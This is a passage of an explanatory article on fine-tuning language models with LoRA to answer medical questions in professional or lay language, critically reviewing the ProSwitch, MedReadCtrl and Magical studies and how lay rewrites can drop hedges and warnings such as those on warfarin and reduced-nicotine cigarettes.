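# Fine-tuning a medical chatbot to switch between professional and lay answers, and the safety questions this raises

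## Medical language for clinicians and for patients, and how a model is fine-tuned

A register is the vocabulary, sentence structure and tone that suit a kind of reader or setting. Medicine has at least two, a professional register that clinicians use among themselves and a lay one for people without medical training. Developers can train a general language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer a medical question in either register on request. The training costs little, and the change in style is easy to see. It is much harder to tell whether the lay answer gives the same advice as the professional one, whether it sounds more certain than the evidence allows, and whether it suits the person who asked.

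Patient.info's *Can I take Warfarin and Ibuprofen together?* (2026) advises patients to avoid the combination because it "significantly increases your risk of serious bleeding", particularly in the stomach or gut. It explains in a few short sentences that warfarin slows blood clotting, while ibuprofen affects the platelets and can irritate the stomach lining. For prescribers, PDR's *Duexis famotidine ibuprofen*, a drug-reference entry on a pill that contains ibuprofen, lists "gastritis, ulceration with or without GI perforation, and/or GI bleeding" (GI stands for gastrointestinal). It then advises caution in patients with other risk factors, among them "anticoagulant therapy", which clinicians know includes warfarin.

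Most of the differences here are expected with a change of register. The lay text uses different terms and shorter sentences, and it explains how warfarin works, which clinicians are expected to know. But the advice also changes, from "use with caution" to "avoid". There is a decent reason for that, since a prescriber can weigh the alternatives and monitor the patient's blood, and a patient at home can't. Even so, a model trained on pairs of texts like these would learn to change the advice along with the vocabulary.

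A lay version can easily lose conditions in the same way. Patients who have to avoid ibuprofen are usually told to take acetaminophen (paracetamol) instead. Yet Consultant360's *Six common underrecognized drug interactions and adverse effects*, an article for clinicians, warns that acetaminophen "can have a significant interaction with warfarin", based on evidence from patients who took a lot of it. "Take paracetamol instead" is plain but omits a limit on the amount. "Can" is a hedge, a word that signals uncertainty, and a lay version that changes it to "does" claims more than the evidence supports. Fidelity is the degree to which a rewritten text keeps the original's medical content, including its conditions, warnings and uncertainty.

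### Why anyone wants two registers

The argument for a lay register is that many people struggle with ordinary medical text. According to Northwestern University's *One in three middle-aged adults struggle with basic, ‘everyday’ health tasks* (2026), 32.5% of patients aged 35 to 64 had limited health literacy, the skills needed to understand and use health information. The researchers asked patients, for instance, to interpret prescription labels and to recall a doctor's instructions after watching a video of a diagnosis. The study's abstract, which Medical Brief reprinted, divides the figure into 13.2% with low health literacy and 19.3% with marginal skills. All 942 patients in that analysis were in primary care in Chicago, so the university's headline about middle-aged adults in general is an extrapolation.

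Other estimates differ widely because they use different thresholds. *Evaluating the Readability, Accessibility, and Quality of Online Health Information* cites a 2023 survey of general literacy in which 28% of US adults scored at or below Level 1, enough to understand only simple sentences, up from 19% in 2017. The same article puts inadequate health literacy at nearly 88% of US adults. That figure and the 32.5% from Chicago cannot be measuring the same thing, and neither is much help by itself in deciding how simple a given leaflet should be.

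Recommendations on reading level agree more closely than the surveys do. The Northwestern University team recommends writing health information at a 6th to 8th grade level, roughly ages 11 to 14 in US schools. The NHS *Content guide*, the style guide for Britain's health service, sets a lower target, a reading age of 9 to 11, but allows 11 to 14 where the medical content makes that too hard. The *Reading age position statement* from the UK's Patient Information Forum (PIF) also recommends 9 to 11. Actual materials are written well above these levels. NHS Providers, the membership body for NHS trusts, cites an audit in which one trust's leaflets and letters had an average reading age of 16.

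A medical chatbot may not need a separate professional register. The NHS writes for health professionals in the same plain style it uses for patients, and its guide cites research finding that most people prefer plain English and that this preference grows with specialist knowledge. If that is right, even experts gain little from long sentences and dense terminology.

Clinicians need different content from patients. For example, Consultant360 advises prescribers that when a patient on warfarin must take the antibiotic TMP-SMX, cutting the warfarin dose by 10% to 20% can help keep clotting in the right range. A doctor can use that advice, but a patient who acted on it alone could come to harm, however plainly it was worded. Medical publishers already handle this by writing separate versions. *Drug Interactions* (Lynch, 2025), a consumer page in the MSD Manuals, links to a version for professionals.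 So "professional" and "lay" answers usually differ in both wording and content, and a model that learns to switch between them learns to change both.

### How a model learns from example answers

A language model takes in text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. To write, the model starts from a text called the prompt, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers set by earlier training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model, called the base model, further on a smaller set of examples.

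In instruction tuning, each example pairs an instruction with the answer the developers want. A pair might hold "answer in plain language", the warfarin question and a good lay reply. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write down the standard goal of such training, which in slightly different letters is to make this sum as large as possible:

Σ log P(tᵢ | q, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here q is the instruction with its question, t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the desired answer, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given q and all the earlier tokens. The sum covers every token of every answer in the training set but leaves out the tokens of q, so the model is trained to write answers rather than questions.

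Suppose the desired answer contains the phrase "may cause bleeding", and the model gives "bleeding" a probability of 0.1 after "may cause". The natural logarithm of 0.1 is about −2.3. If a small change to the weights raises the probability to 0.5, the logarithm rises to about −0.7, and so the sum rises too. Training consists of many such changes. *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025), a paper on reducing the memory that fine-tuning needs, gives the same objective under its usual name, cross-entropy loss against the ground-truth answers.

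This sum has no term specific to medicine. The word "may" is one token among a few hundred and has no more weight than "the". If the example answers leave out hedges, the model scores better by leaving them out too. Any fidelity the tuned model has must come from the examples, from what the base model already had, or from an extra term that developers add.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each task needs its own complete copy of the model. Each copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction that is added to them.

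Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Each matrix receives a list of numbers x, which represents the text at that point in the computation, and turns it into another list. Without LoRA the output is W₀x, where W₀ is the original matrix. With LoRA it is:

y = W₀x + BAx

Training changes only the two new matrices, A and B, and leaves W₀ frozen. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns, with r much smaller than d or k. A reduces the k numbers in x to r numbers, and B expands those to d numbers. The result is the same length as W₀x, and the model adds the two.

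The number r, called the rank, sets how many independent directions the correction can push the output in. At rank 1, the correction is a multiple of one fixed list of numbers, whatever the input. At rank 8, it can be any mixture of eight such lists.

Training starts with small random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model at first behaves exactly like its base model. In practice, developers also multiply BAx by a constant, α/r, which controls the strength of the correction. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) applied LoRA to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with r = 8 and α = 32, which gives a multiplier of 4. The training updated less than 1% of the weights.

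The saving is easy to work out for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a size found in the smaller Llama models:

- W₀ holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers, all frozen.
- A holds 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers at rank 8, and B holds 4,096 × 8 = 32,768.
- Training therefore adjusts 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of 16,777,216.

Doubling the rank doubles the share of a matrix's parameters that LoRA trains. The share can be far smaller across a whole model, because developers often apply LoRA to only some of the matrices. Hu and colleagues applied it with rank 4 to two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, which cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

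LoRA rests on the hypothesis that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a low-rank change. Its developers found that a rank of one or two could suffice on GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288. But their large-scale tests were on tasks such as turning questions into database queries and summarising conversations, and success there doesn't guarantee that a low-rank change can restyle a medical text and keep its meaning. In *Magical*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) doubt that it can. They compared a model's internal activity for expert texts and for the lay versions that a LoRA-tuned model wrote, and found that the two differed in the part of the activity that they associate with meaning. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, since a lay text that adds explanations and cuts detail should produce somewhat different activity even when it is faithful to the original.

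The trained A and B matrices make up an adapter. Developers can keep it as a separate file, or add BA to W₀ once and store the result. The merged model runs as fast as the original. The method has hardly changed since 2021. *BaLoRA* (2026), a variant, starts from the same equation and merging step.

### Three ways to switch register

Developers can train a single model on both kinds of answer and use the instruction to select between them. *ProSwitch* (Zong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used one instruction for "detailed steps using technical professional expressions" and another for "a simple explanation using casual non-professional expressions". When asked whether levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, can disturb sleep, the model answered yes in both registers. The professional answer covered the neurotransmitter GABA, slow-wave and REM sleep, and vivid dreams and nightmares. The lay answer mentioned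 daytime tiredness and trouble falling asleep at night but left out nightmares, which a patient would probably want to know about.

Another option is to train a separate adapter for each register and swap them on one base model. Hu and colleagues describe switching adapters by subtracting one product BA from the weights and adding another. A hundred adapters for GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes together with the base model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. If a clinician and a patient write in at the same moment, a model with one adapter merged into its weights cannot easily serve both in the same batch, and keeping the adapters unmerged makes the model somewhat slower. Something outside the model also has to choose the adapter, so the operator needs a way to tell who is asking.

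Liao and colleagues tested whether separate adapters help, but they used three styles of lay summary, each from a different collection, rather than lay and professional language. They trained either one adapter of rank 24 on all three collections or three adapters of rank 8 on one collection each, keeping the total number of trained weights the same. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the three small adapters scored higher on all twelve measures of overlap with human-written summaries, by a little on one collection and by more on the other two. With larger models, the three adapters usually scored higher, but not always. The larger-model figures need some caution because the results table gives identical single-adapter scores for two different base models, which looks like a copying error. Their final design is a hybrid in which all the styles share one matrix A, each style has its own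 matrix B, and a hard switch turns on one B at a time.

The simplest option is to skip the training and ask an existing model for the register in the prompt. How well this works depends heavily on the model. In *MedReadCtrl*, Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked several models for text at each US school grade from 1 to 12 and measured the grade of the output with standard readability formulas. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 produced text of nearly the same difficulty whatever grade they requested. Text from GPT-4 and Claude 3 got harder as the requested grade rose, but it was further from the target at the higher grades. A Llama 3 that the researchers had fine-tuned for this task matched the requested grades closely.

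However, the tuned model did only slightly better than GPT-4. Across three medical datasets, it missed the requested grade by 2.00 grades on average, compared with 2.36 for GPT-4. Tuning got a small open model to follow a request it had otherwise ignored, but put it only about a third of a school grade ahead of a large commercial model. GPT-4 and Claude 3 are now several generations old, and a developer starting today would do well to try prompting a current model before training anything.

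## The ProSwitch experiment in training one model to answer in two styles

ProSwitch uses one model for both professional and lay answers, and the instruction specifies which style to use. Zong and colleagues first posted the work in March 2024 and published it in conference proceedings in December 2025, with the same results. The models date from 2023 and 2024. The base model is Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama2-Chat, and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote most of the training answers. Current models have far more medical knowledge, so the accuracy figures below are mainly useful for comparing the models in the study with each other.

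### Building the training pairs

Zong and colleagues did not have the ideal training set, which would hold thousands of medical questions, each with a professional and a lay answer that agree. They started instead from BioASQ and PubMedQA, two public collections of questions whose answers come from biomedical research papers. BioASQ supplied 8,021 question-answer pairs and PubMedQA 1,000, most of them in the professional style.

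The researchers sorted the pairs into four types, because a list of items reads differently from an explanation in any register:

- List questions ask for several items, such as the DNA sequences most prone to a certain structure.
- Yes/no questions ask whether something is so.
- Factoid questions ask for one specific fact, such as which signalling pathway a drug inhibits.
- Summary questions ask for a general account, such as "What is clathrin?"

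BioASQ already had these labels. For PubMedQA, GPT-4 assigned them after seeing a few examples, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

GPT-4 then wrote new answers until the set held 24,000 pairs, with 3,000 for each combination of the two styles and four question types. At most 9,021 of the pairs came from the original collections, so GPT-4 wrote at least 62% of the set. It wrote at least 76% of the 6,000 pairs for list questions, since the collections had only 1,437 of that type.

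It is unclear how GPT-4 produced the lay answers. According to the main text, it rephrased existing answers to make more professional ones, but answered directly in casual language to make lay ones. However, the prompt in the appendix has a slot for the original answer and says that GPT-4 may rephrase it. If GPT-4 answered directly, it relied on its training instead of starting from a research paper's findings, as it would when rephrasing, so a lay answer could contradict the professional answer to the same question. The researchers sampled some output by hand when they chose the prompt, but acknowledge that they did not fully inspect the generated data.

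A lay answer can change the meaning of the original even when it follows it closely. In the published version, Zong and colleagues illustrate the two styles with a question about which human cells make a protein called CIDEC. The professional answer says the protein is abundant in fat cells and undetectable in normal liver, but that its level in the liver rises during fasting or in patients with fatty liver caused by genetics or diet. The lay answer says it appears in the liver "when you're fasting or indulging in lots of junk food", which replaces the disease with a bad diet and omits the genetic cause. This error is harmless, but the same kind of rewriting could remove a group of patients from a drug warning.

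The questions in BioASQ and PubMedQA are mostly ones a researcher would ask, so a model trained on them gets little practice in giving advice. Few patients would ask about CIDEC, for example. The researchers built a second test set, IcliniqPro, from a website where patients put questions to doctors. But they kept only questions that needed specific knowledge and that the patient had stated "directly without personal feelings", which removes much of what makes patients' questions different from researchers' questions.

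### Three levels of instruction and the training run

The researchers trained three versions of the model on instructions of increasing detail. ProSwitch-B had basic instructions, one sentence for each style. ProSwitch-T had eight instructions, one for each combination of the two styles and four question types. For list questions, for example, the instructions were to give a list of items with an explanation of each.

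For ProSwitch-K, the researchers put extra text, which they call knowledge, before the instruction. For a professional answer, this was a passage from a research article related to the question, and the model had to follow its style. For a lay answer, it was a fixed description of lay style, which mentioned analogies, phrasal verbs and fewer technical expressions. So only the professional instruction contained medical evidence on the question. If the model also received this text during testing, its professional answers had a source that its lay answers lacked.

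Each version is a LoRA fine-tune of Llama2-Chat. Training made three passes through the 24,000 pairs and took about four hours on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics card. It updated the trainable weights after every 128 pairs, or roughly 560 times in all. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 0.00002. The paper does not give the LoRA rank, so readers cannot calculate what share of the weights the training changed.

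The researchers selected 200 questions for testing and had each model answer them in both styles. They give 24,000 as both the size of the whole dataset and the number of pairs they trained on, so it is unclear whether they kept the test questions out of training. If they did not, the tuned models had been trained on the answers, unlike the untuned models in the comparison.

### Three scores for style

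Zong and colleagues treat a text as professional if it has many technical terms and many steps of reasoning, and they measure this with three scores. The definition is their own, and they say it needs further checking.

The terminology hit gap is the difference between the average number of technical terms in professional answers and the average in lay answers:

THG = | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n − (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ)/n |

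Here n is the number of questions, and p₁ and l₁ are the numbers of terms in the professional and lay answers to question 1. Suppose a model answers three questions. Its professional answers contain 5, 3 and 4 terms, an average of 4. Its lay answers contain 1, 0 and 2, an average of 1, so the gap is 3. A model that averaged 10 terms in its professional answers and 7 in its lay answers would also have a gap of 3, though most laypeople would struggle with its lay answers.

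A program finds the terms by matching phrases against a list from MeSH, the US National Library of Medicine's vocabulary for indexing medical papers. The researchers say they took the "QualifierNames" from MeSH. Qualifiers are broad subheadings such as "metabolism" and "adverse effects", and MeSH stores the names of diseases and drugs elsewhere. If the list contains only qualifiers, the score misses most of the words that make medical text hard for a layperson.

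The reasoning step gap uses the same formula with steps instead of terms. GPT-4 rewrites each answer as a numbered chain of reasoning, and a program counts the steps.

Pro F1 measures how often the model produced the style that the instruction asked for. To set a standard, three volunteers labelled 300 question-answer pairs as professional, non-professional or unsure, and the researchers kept those on which the volunteers agreed. The cut-offs that fitted these labels best were one technical term and four reasoning steps. A program then classifies each new answer by the cut-offs and compares the result with the style requested. The F1 score combines the two kinds of mistake:

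F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of professional answers that the program classifies as professional, FP is the number of lay answers it wrongly classifies as professional, and FN is the number of professional answers it misses. If 160 of 200 professional answers and 60 of 200 lay answers pass the cut-offs, F1 is 320 / (320 + 60 + 40), or 0.76.

A score of 0.6 on this measure is lower than a model would get by ignoring the instruction and writing all 400 answers professionally. Such a model would have 200 true positives, 200 false positives and no false negatives, for an F1 of 0.67.

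### Style scores against the other models

The researchers compared ProSwitch with three other models and two older techniques. The models were the untuned Llama2-Chat, the large commercial model GPT-4-Turbo, and ChatDoctor, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on conversations between patients and doctors. The techniques were a method from Etinger and Black (2019) for changing the formality of a text and one from Liu and Demberg (2023) for writing summaries aimed at experts or laypeople.

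In the table, PubMedPro is the test set from BioASQ and PubMedQA. Each cell gives the terminology hit gap, the reasoning step gap and Pro F1, in that order.

| Model | PubMedPro | IcliniqPro |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat | 2.92 / 0.58 / 0.63 | 2.28 / 0.62 / 0.51 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3.19 / 0.63 / 0.66 | 2.79 / 1.56 / 0.70 |
| ChatDoctor | 1.74 / 0.33 / 0.60 | 1.68 / 0.89 / 0.44 |
| Formality method | 0.48 / 0.46 / 0.62 | not tested |
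| Summary method | 1.68 / 0.84 / 0.65 | 1.32 / 2.57 / 0.69 |
| ProSwitch-B | 3.44 / 0.74 / 0.70 | 3.38 / 3.04 / 0.76 |
| ProSwitch-T | 4.04 / 1.06 / 0.73 | 3.58 / 3.31 / 0.81 |
| ProSwitch-K | 3.26 / 2.32 / 0.77 | 3.30 / 3.84 / 0.79 |

Training clearly widened the gap between the styles. All three versions of ProSwitch beat every alternative on terminology and Pro F1 in both test sets. They also had larger gaps in reasoning steps, except that ProSwitch-B had a smaller one than the summary method on PubMedPro. The instructions that varied with question type produced the largest difference in vocabulary, while those with article passages produced the largest difference in reasoning on both sets.

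ChatDoctor did worse than the untuned Llama2-Chat on most of these scores, despite its medical training. Conversations between patients and doctors contain plenty of medical information, but they don't train a model to separate professional from lay style.

On PubMedPro, none of the five alternatives reached 0.67, the Pro F1 that a model would get by writing every answer professionally, assuming that Pro F1 counts professional answers as the positive class. The reason may be that lay answers also had many reasoning steps. Llama2-Chat's professional answers averaged 5.29 steps, 0.58 more than its lay answers, which puts the lay answers at about 4.7 if both figures come from the same test. That is above the cut-off of four. The same subtraction for ProSwitch, averaged over its three versions, gives about 4.5. Part of the cause may be that the researchers added a line to test questions in both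 styles asking for "a single paragraph containing detailed explanations". Even simple answers to that request will have several steps.

ProSwitch's professional answers averaged 336 units of length, compared with 418.5 for Llama2-Chat and 724 for GPT-4-Turbo, and contained more reasoning steps for their length than either model's. The professional style it learned was therefore at least not a matter of writing more.

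The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 wrote the lay answers that ProSwitch learned from. GPT-4 wrote them from a prompt that contained sample answers and a description of the style. The paper reports no test in which GPT-4-Turbo answered with that same prompt, which might have closed much of the gap without any training.

The researchers also checked whether tuning had damaged the model's general ability, using BERTScore and BLEURT, two automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer. ProSwitch-K scored 0.78 on BERTScore and 0.548 on BLEURT, up from 0.73 and 0.485 for the base model. GPT-4-Turbo matched it on BLEURT. These gains could come partly from the article passages, since the reference answers also come from research articles.

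### Full fine-tuning and a different subject

LoRA was cheaper than training all the weights, but it gave up some performance. Averaged over the three kinds of instruction, full fine-tuning did better on two of the three style scores:

| Training method | Terminology hit gap | Reasoning step gap | Pro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 3.58 | 1.37 | 0.73 |
| Full fine-tuning | 3.35 | 1.60 | 0.77 |

The fully tuned model wrote longer answers with more reasoning and fewer technical terms. Zong and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning learns expression better than wording. The differences are small and might change if the models were trained again, because the researchers averaged over repeated answers from each model rather than over repeated training runs. They also report no human ratings for the fully tuned model. The experiment therefore cannot resolve Liao and colleagues' doubt about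 whether a low-rank change can alter style and preserve meaning.

The researchers then tested the medically trained models, without further training, on computer support questions from an IBM forum. Pro F1 was 0.57 for ProSwitch-B, 0.63 for ProSwitch-T and 0.69 for ProSwitch-K, compared with 0.46 for Llama2-Chat and 0.51 for GPT-4-Turbo. The reasoning step gap reached 4.07 with ProSwitch-K, but professional answers had on average at most 0.36 more technical terms than lay ones. The list of computing terms had only 352 entries, which may partly explain the small terminology gap.

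In the published version, Zong and colleagues take the result as evidence that style switching transfers to other fields with fairly few resources. That seems right for the structure of an answer, but there is much less evidence that vocabulary transfers, and the test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

### What human raters found

Five postgraduate students scored each pair of answers from 1 to 5 for how clearly the two differed in professionalism, and each answer from 1 to 5 for fluency, meaning how easy it was to read. Two medical researchers judged accuracy by marking each answer true, false or unknown. The accuracy figure is the proportion they marked true, so an answer marked unknown lowers it as much as one marked false.

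| Model | Style separation | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat | 3.60 | 3.97 | 0.65 |
| ChatDoctor | 3.02 | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 3.75 | 4.43 | 0.72 |
| Formality method | 2.38 | 3.32 | 0.56 |
| Summary method | 3.18 | 4.11 | 0.69 |
| ProSwitch-B | 3.91 | 4.05 | 0.67 |
| ProSwitch-T | 4.28 | 4.13 | 0.67 |
| ProSwitch-K | 4.23 | 4.25 | 0.72 |

The students confirmed that tuning separated the styles. Their average score rose from 3.60 for the base model to 4.28 for ProSwitch-T, and the share of pairs they scored 4 or 5 rose from 57% to 90%. Their ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores because the students did not have to rely on counts of terms or steps.

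Accuracy changed much less. ProSwitch-B and ProSwitch-T scored 2 percentage points above the base model, and ProSwitch-K scored 7 points above it. If the two researchers marked all 400 answers from each model, chance in the choice of questions gives each figure a margin of error of between 4 and 5 points either way, so the 2-point differences could easily be due to chance. The 7-point gain may be real, but it may come from the article passages that only ProSwitch-K's professional instructions included.

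ChatDoctor had the highest accuracy and, apart from the formality method, the lowest style separation. But it is nearly twice the size of the ProSwitch models and learned from different data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of style training. Compared with each other, the three ProSwitch versions show no sign of a trade-off between medical accuracy and style switching.

A bigger gap for patient safety is that the study does not report accuracy separately for professional and lay answers. An overall accuracy of 0.67 could mean that a model was right 67% of the time in both registers, or that 80% of its professional answers and only 54% of its lay answers were right. Patients would be much worse off in the second case. The two researchers marked the answers individually, so the split should be easy to calculate from the original records.

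A "true" mark also doesn't mean that a lay answer kept the professional answer's qualifications, because an answer can omit a warning even if everything it states is correct. The raters were not asked about omissions, hedges or whether the two answers agreed.

The paper's sample answers offer a little evidence on whether a model's professional and lay answers agree, and some of it favours tuning. One question was whether mammalian genomes have regions free of transposons, which are stretches of DNA that can move around the genome. Llama2-Chat changed the facts along with the style, placing these regions near transposon insertion points in its professional answer but near the centromere or the ends of chromosomes in its lay answer. ProSwitch's two answers were consistent, although the lay one was much less detailed. The researchers chose these samples to show their model's strengths, so the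 samples cannot show how common such contradictions are.

### The cigarette example in the data prompt

The prompt that GPT-4 used to write training answers contains one sample of each style. The professional sample takes about 40 words to describe gingipains, enzymes from a bacterium that causes gum disease. The lay sample answers the question "Are reduced-nicotine cigarettes effective for smoking cessation?" with "Yes, reduced-nicotine cigarettes are effective for smoking cessation."

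This answer is an odd example of lay writing. It uses "smoking cessation", a clinician's phrase for quitting, and repeats the question without explaining anything. It also makes an unqualified medical claim, while the trials support only a weaker one.

The best-supported finding is that people smoke less after switching, though cutting down from 15 cigarettes a day to 8, for example, is not quitting. Wake Forest University School of Medicine's *New study finds smokers are unlikely to smoke more* (2026) describes a review of 17 randomised trials with more than 5,500 participants. Most participants smoked fewer cigarettes after switching, and the reviewers found little evidence that people smoked more to make up for the missing nicotine.

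There is also some evidence on quitting. Hatsukami, Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced nicotine in cigarettes in a marketplace with alternative nicotine systems*, randomly assigned 438 daily smokers to cigarettes with either very little nicotine or a normal amount. After 12 weeks, breath tests confirmed that 18.6% of the low-nicotine group had not smoked for seven days, against 6.9% of the other group. That is a substantial effect, especially as only 7% of participants had planned to quit within a month. However, everyone in the trial could also get e-cigarettes, nicotine patches and similar products, and most of those in the low-nicotine group who quit smoking were using e-cigarettes. The result therefore applies to low-nicotine cigarettes combined with access to these products, over three months.

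Someone who asks whether reduced-nicotine cigarettes help people quit probably wants to quit, but many of the trials recruited people who did not. *Randomized Trial of Reduced-Nicotine Standards for Cigarettes* (2015), for example, accepted only smokers with no current interest in quitting. *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential* (Donny and White, 2022) found mixed results among people who are trying to quit. In one trial cited in the review, combining the cigarettes with nicotine patches for two weeks led to weaker cravings but no more quitting than patches alone.

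*A randomized trial of nicotine replacement therapy in combination with reduced-nicotine cigarettes* reported a better result for the combination. Of the people who used both, 32.8% went four weeks without smoking, compared with 21.9% of those who had nicotine replacement and ordinary cigarettes, and 16.4% of those who had reduced-nicotine cigarettes and a placebo patch. On that evidence, reduced-nicotine cigarettes add something to a patch but are no better than a patch when used alone.

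The missing warning is at least as serious as the missing "may". According to Donny and White, low-nicotine cigarettes remain extremely harmful if smoked like ordinary ones, because most of the damage comes from burning tobacco. In a US survey they cite, more than 47% of smokers thought that 30 years on low-nicotine cigarettes would carry a lower risk of cancer than 30 years on the brand they normally smoked. A medical chatbot that answers only "yes" could easily strengthen that belief.

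A faithful answer can still be plain: "They may help some people quit, especially with nicotine patches. But in a recent trial, most people who switched were still smoking after 12 weeks. These cigarettes are still very harmful." This answer has short sentences and no technical terms, but it keeps the uncertainty and the warning.

GPT-4 may have learned from the original sample that lay answers are short and certain and give no reasons. The two samples answer different questions, so GPT-4 had no example of the same content in both styles. The professional sample contains a cautious phrase, "has been associated with", but the lay sample has none. If GPT-4 followed this pattern across thousands of lay answers, ProSwitch would have learned to drop hedges whenever the instruction asked for casual language.

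How far this happened is unknown. The prompt also described the style in words, and that description may have outweighed a single example. ProSwitch's lay answer about levetiracetam kept the word "can". Zong and colleagues do not report how many hedges each half of their training set contains. Counting them would be a simple check, and anyone who reuses the prompt could replace the cigarette answer with a qualified one.

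## Other experiments in fine-tuning and prompting for reading level

ProSwitch has only two settings, professional and lay, although lay readers differ widely in how well they read. Two studies from 2025 trained models for finer control. MedReadCtrl writes at a requested US school grade level, and Magical switches between several styles of lay summary. In 2026, other researchers tried newer commercial models with only a prompt, and the results were good enough that it is unclear whether such training is still worth doing.

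### Training a model to write at a school grade

Tran and colleagues built MedReadCtrl from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Each training example held an input text, an instruction to write an output "with a readability score around" some number, and the output itself. The table of training data lists 12,400 examples from five existing collections, two medical and three general, though one passage of the paper names only the general ones. Apparently a program measured the grade of each existing output and put that number into the instruction as the target. This saves work, since nobody has to write the same text at twelve levels. But the training data may never include one medical text at two different grades, so the model has to learn without direct comparisons which changes affect the grade and which affect the meaning.

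The researchers do not state whether they trained all the weights or only a LoRA adapter, but their setup suggests an adapter. They updated the weights with Adam, which in full fine-tuning keeps about four numbers in memory for every weight. A model with 8 billion weights would therefore need at least 64 gigabytes, not counting space for the text itself, and their two graphics cards had 80 gigabytes in total. Liao and colleagues also used the same learning rate, 0.0003, for LoRA on a Llama model of about the same size. This evidence is circumstantial, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which method to use.

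MedReadCtrl missed the requested grade level by an average of 2.00 grades across three different tests, against 2.36 for GPT-4. On definitions of medical jargon, the average errors were 1.39 for MedReadCtrl and 1.59 for GPT-4. On medical reports from a collection the researchers kept out of training, they were 1.74 and 1.91. On sentences from patient records, they were 2.88 and 3.57, so a request for grade 6 could easily produce text at grade 3 or grade 9. Some of this error probably comes from the measurement, because a single long word can greatly change the grade of a one-sentence text. The paper also mislabels the formula for Flesch Reading Ease, on which higher numbers mean easier text, as a grade formula. This is presumably a mistake in the write-up, since using that formula in the experiment would have made the averages meaningless.

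Experts preferred MedReadCtrl's output to GPT-4's by 71.7% to 23.3%. Two experts, both co-authors of the paper, saw the two models' outputs in random order for each of 30 medical texts. Tran and colleagues counted each expert's verdict separately. Of the 60 verdicts, 43 favoured MedReadCtrl, 14 favoured GPT-4 and 3 were ties. The experts agreed so often that the 60 verdicts carry little more information than 30 would. They also had to consider how well each output fitted the requested grade, which MedReadCtrl had been trained to match. Language models acting as judges preferred MedReadCtrl by a smaller margin, 60.0% to 37.1%.

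The experts also rated each output from 1 to 5 for accuracy, clarity, consistency with the original and fluency. The table gives the average of all four ratings, then the accuracy rating alone, averaged over the three medical collections.

| Requested grade | GPT-4, all ratings | MedReadCtrl, all ratings | GPT-4, accuracy | MedReadCtrl, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.77 | 4.33 | 4.13 | 4.33 |
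| 5 | 4.10 | 4.55 | 4.17 | 4.57 |
| 8 | 4.38 | 4.75 | 4.42 | 4.80 |
| 11 | 4.44 | 4.63 | 4.58 | 4.70 |

GPT-4 and MedReadCtrl both did worst at grade 2. Much of MedReadCtrl's lead there is in clarity, which the rating guide defines as how well a text fits the grade level. MedReadCtrl scored 4.27 for clarity and GPT-4 scored 2.92, while the gap in accuracy was only 0.2 points. Accuracy was lower at grade 2 than at grade 11 for both models, by 0.45 points for GPT-4 and 0.37 for MedReadCtrl. These figures are rough because they come from 30 texts, but they suggest that very simple medical text is harder to get right, and that training for it reduces the problem without removing it.

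In one sample output, MedReadCtrl turned "increasing chest pain episodes" into "he gets hurt in his chest a lot", which makes a possible heart symptom sound like an injury. Tran and colleagues report this as a failure, but some of the examples they present as successes are also worrying. At grade 2, GPT-4's output described a spinal scan as an X-ray taken after an injection of dye. MedReadCtrl's version was "a special picture of the spine that helps doctors see inside", and the researchers praise it for avoiding the words "X-ray" and "dye". A patient who has reacted badly to dye before would want to know that the scan uses it. In another example, MedReadCtrl changed the blood in a patient's phlegm to "a little bit of red".

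Raising the target reading grade can also add content. GPT-4 wrote "I will check back in three months" at every grade. At grade 11, MedReadCtrl expanded this into a description of an appointment to assess the patient's condition and decide on changes to the treatment plan. If the original note was as short as GPT-4's version suggests, MedReadCtrl made the text more advanced by adding a purpose for the visit that wasn't in the note.

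### One shared matrix and several lay styles

Magical is based on the finding that a separate adapter for each lay style usually works better than one adapter for all of them. Liao and colleagues used summaries from Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, and from the journals eLife and PLOS Genetics. The three sources differ a lot in what they count as a lay summary. By one readability score, only eLife's lay versions were easier to read than the expert texts they came from.

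With one matrix A for all three styles and a separate B for each, the LoRA equation becomes:

y = W₀x + α₁B₁Ax + α₂B₂Ax + α₃B₃Ax

The hard switch sets one α to 1 and the others to 0, so only one B is active. A is meant to learn which content to keep, and each B how to express it in one style. Sharing A also saves space. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 8, A and each B contain 32,768 numbers apiece. Three separate adapters need 6 × 32,768 = 196,608 numbers, while one A and three Bs need 4 × 32,768 = 131,072, a third fewer.

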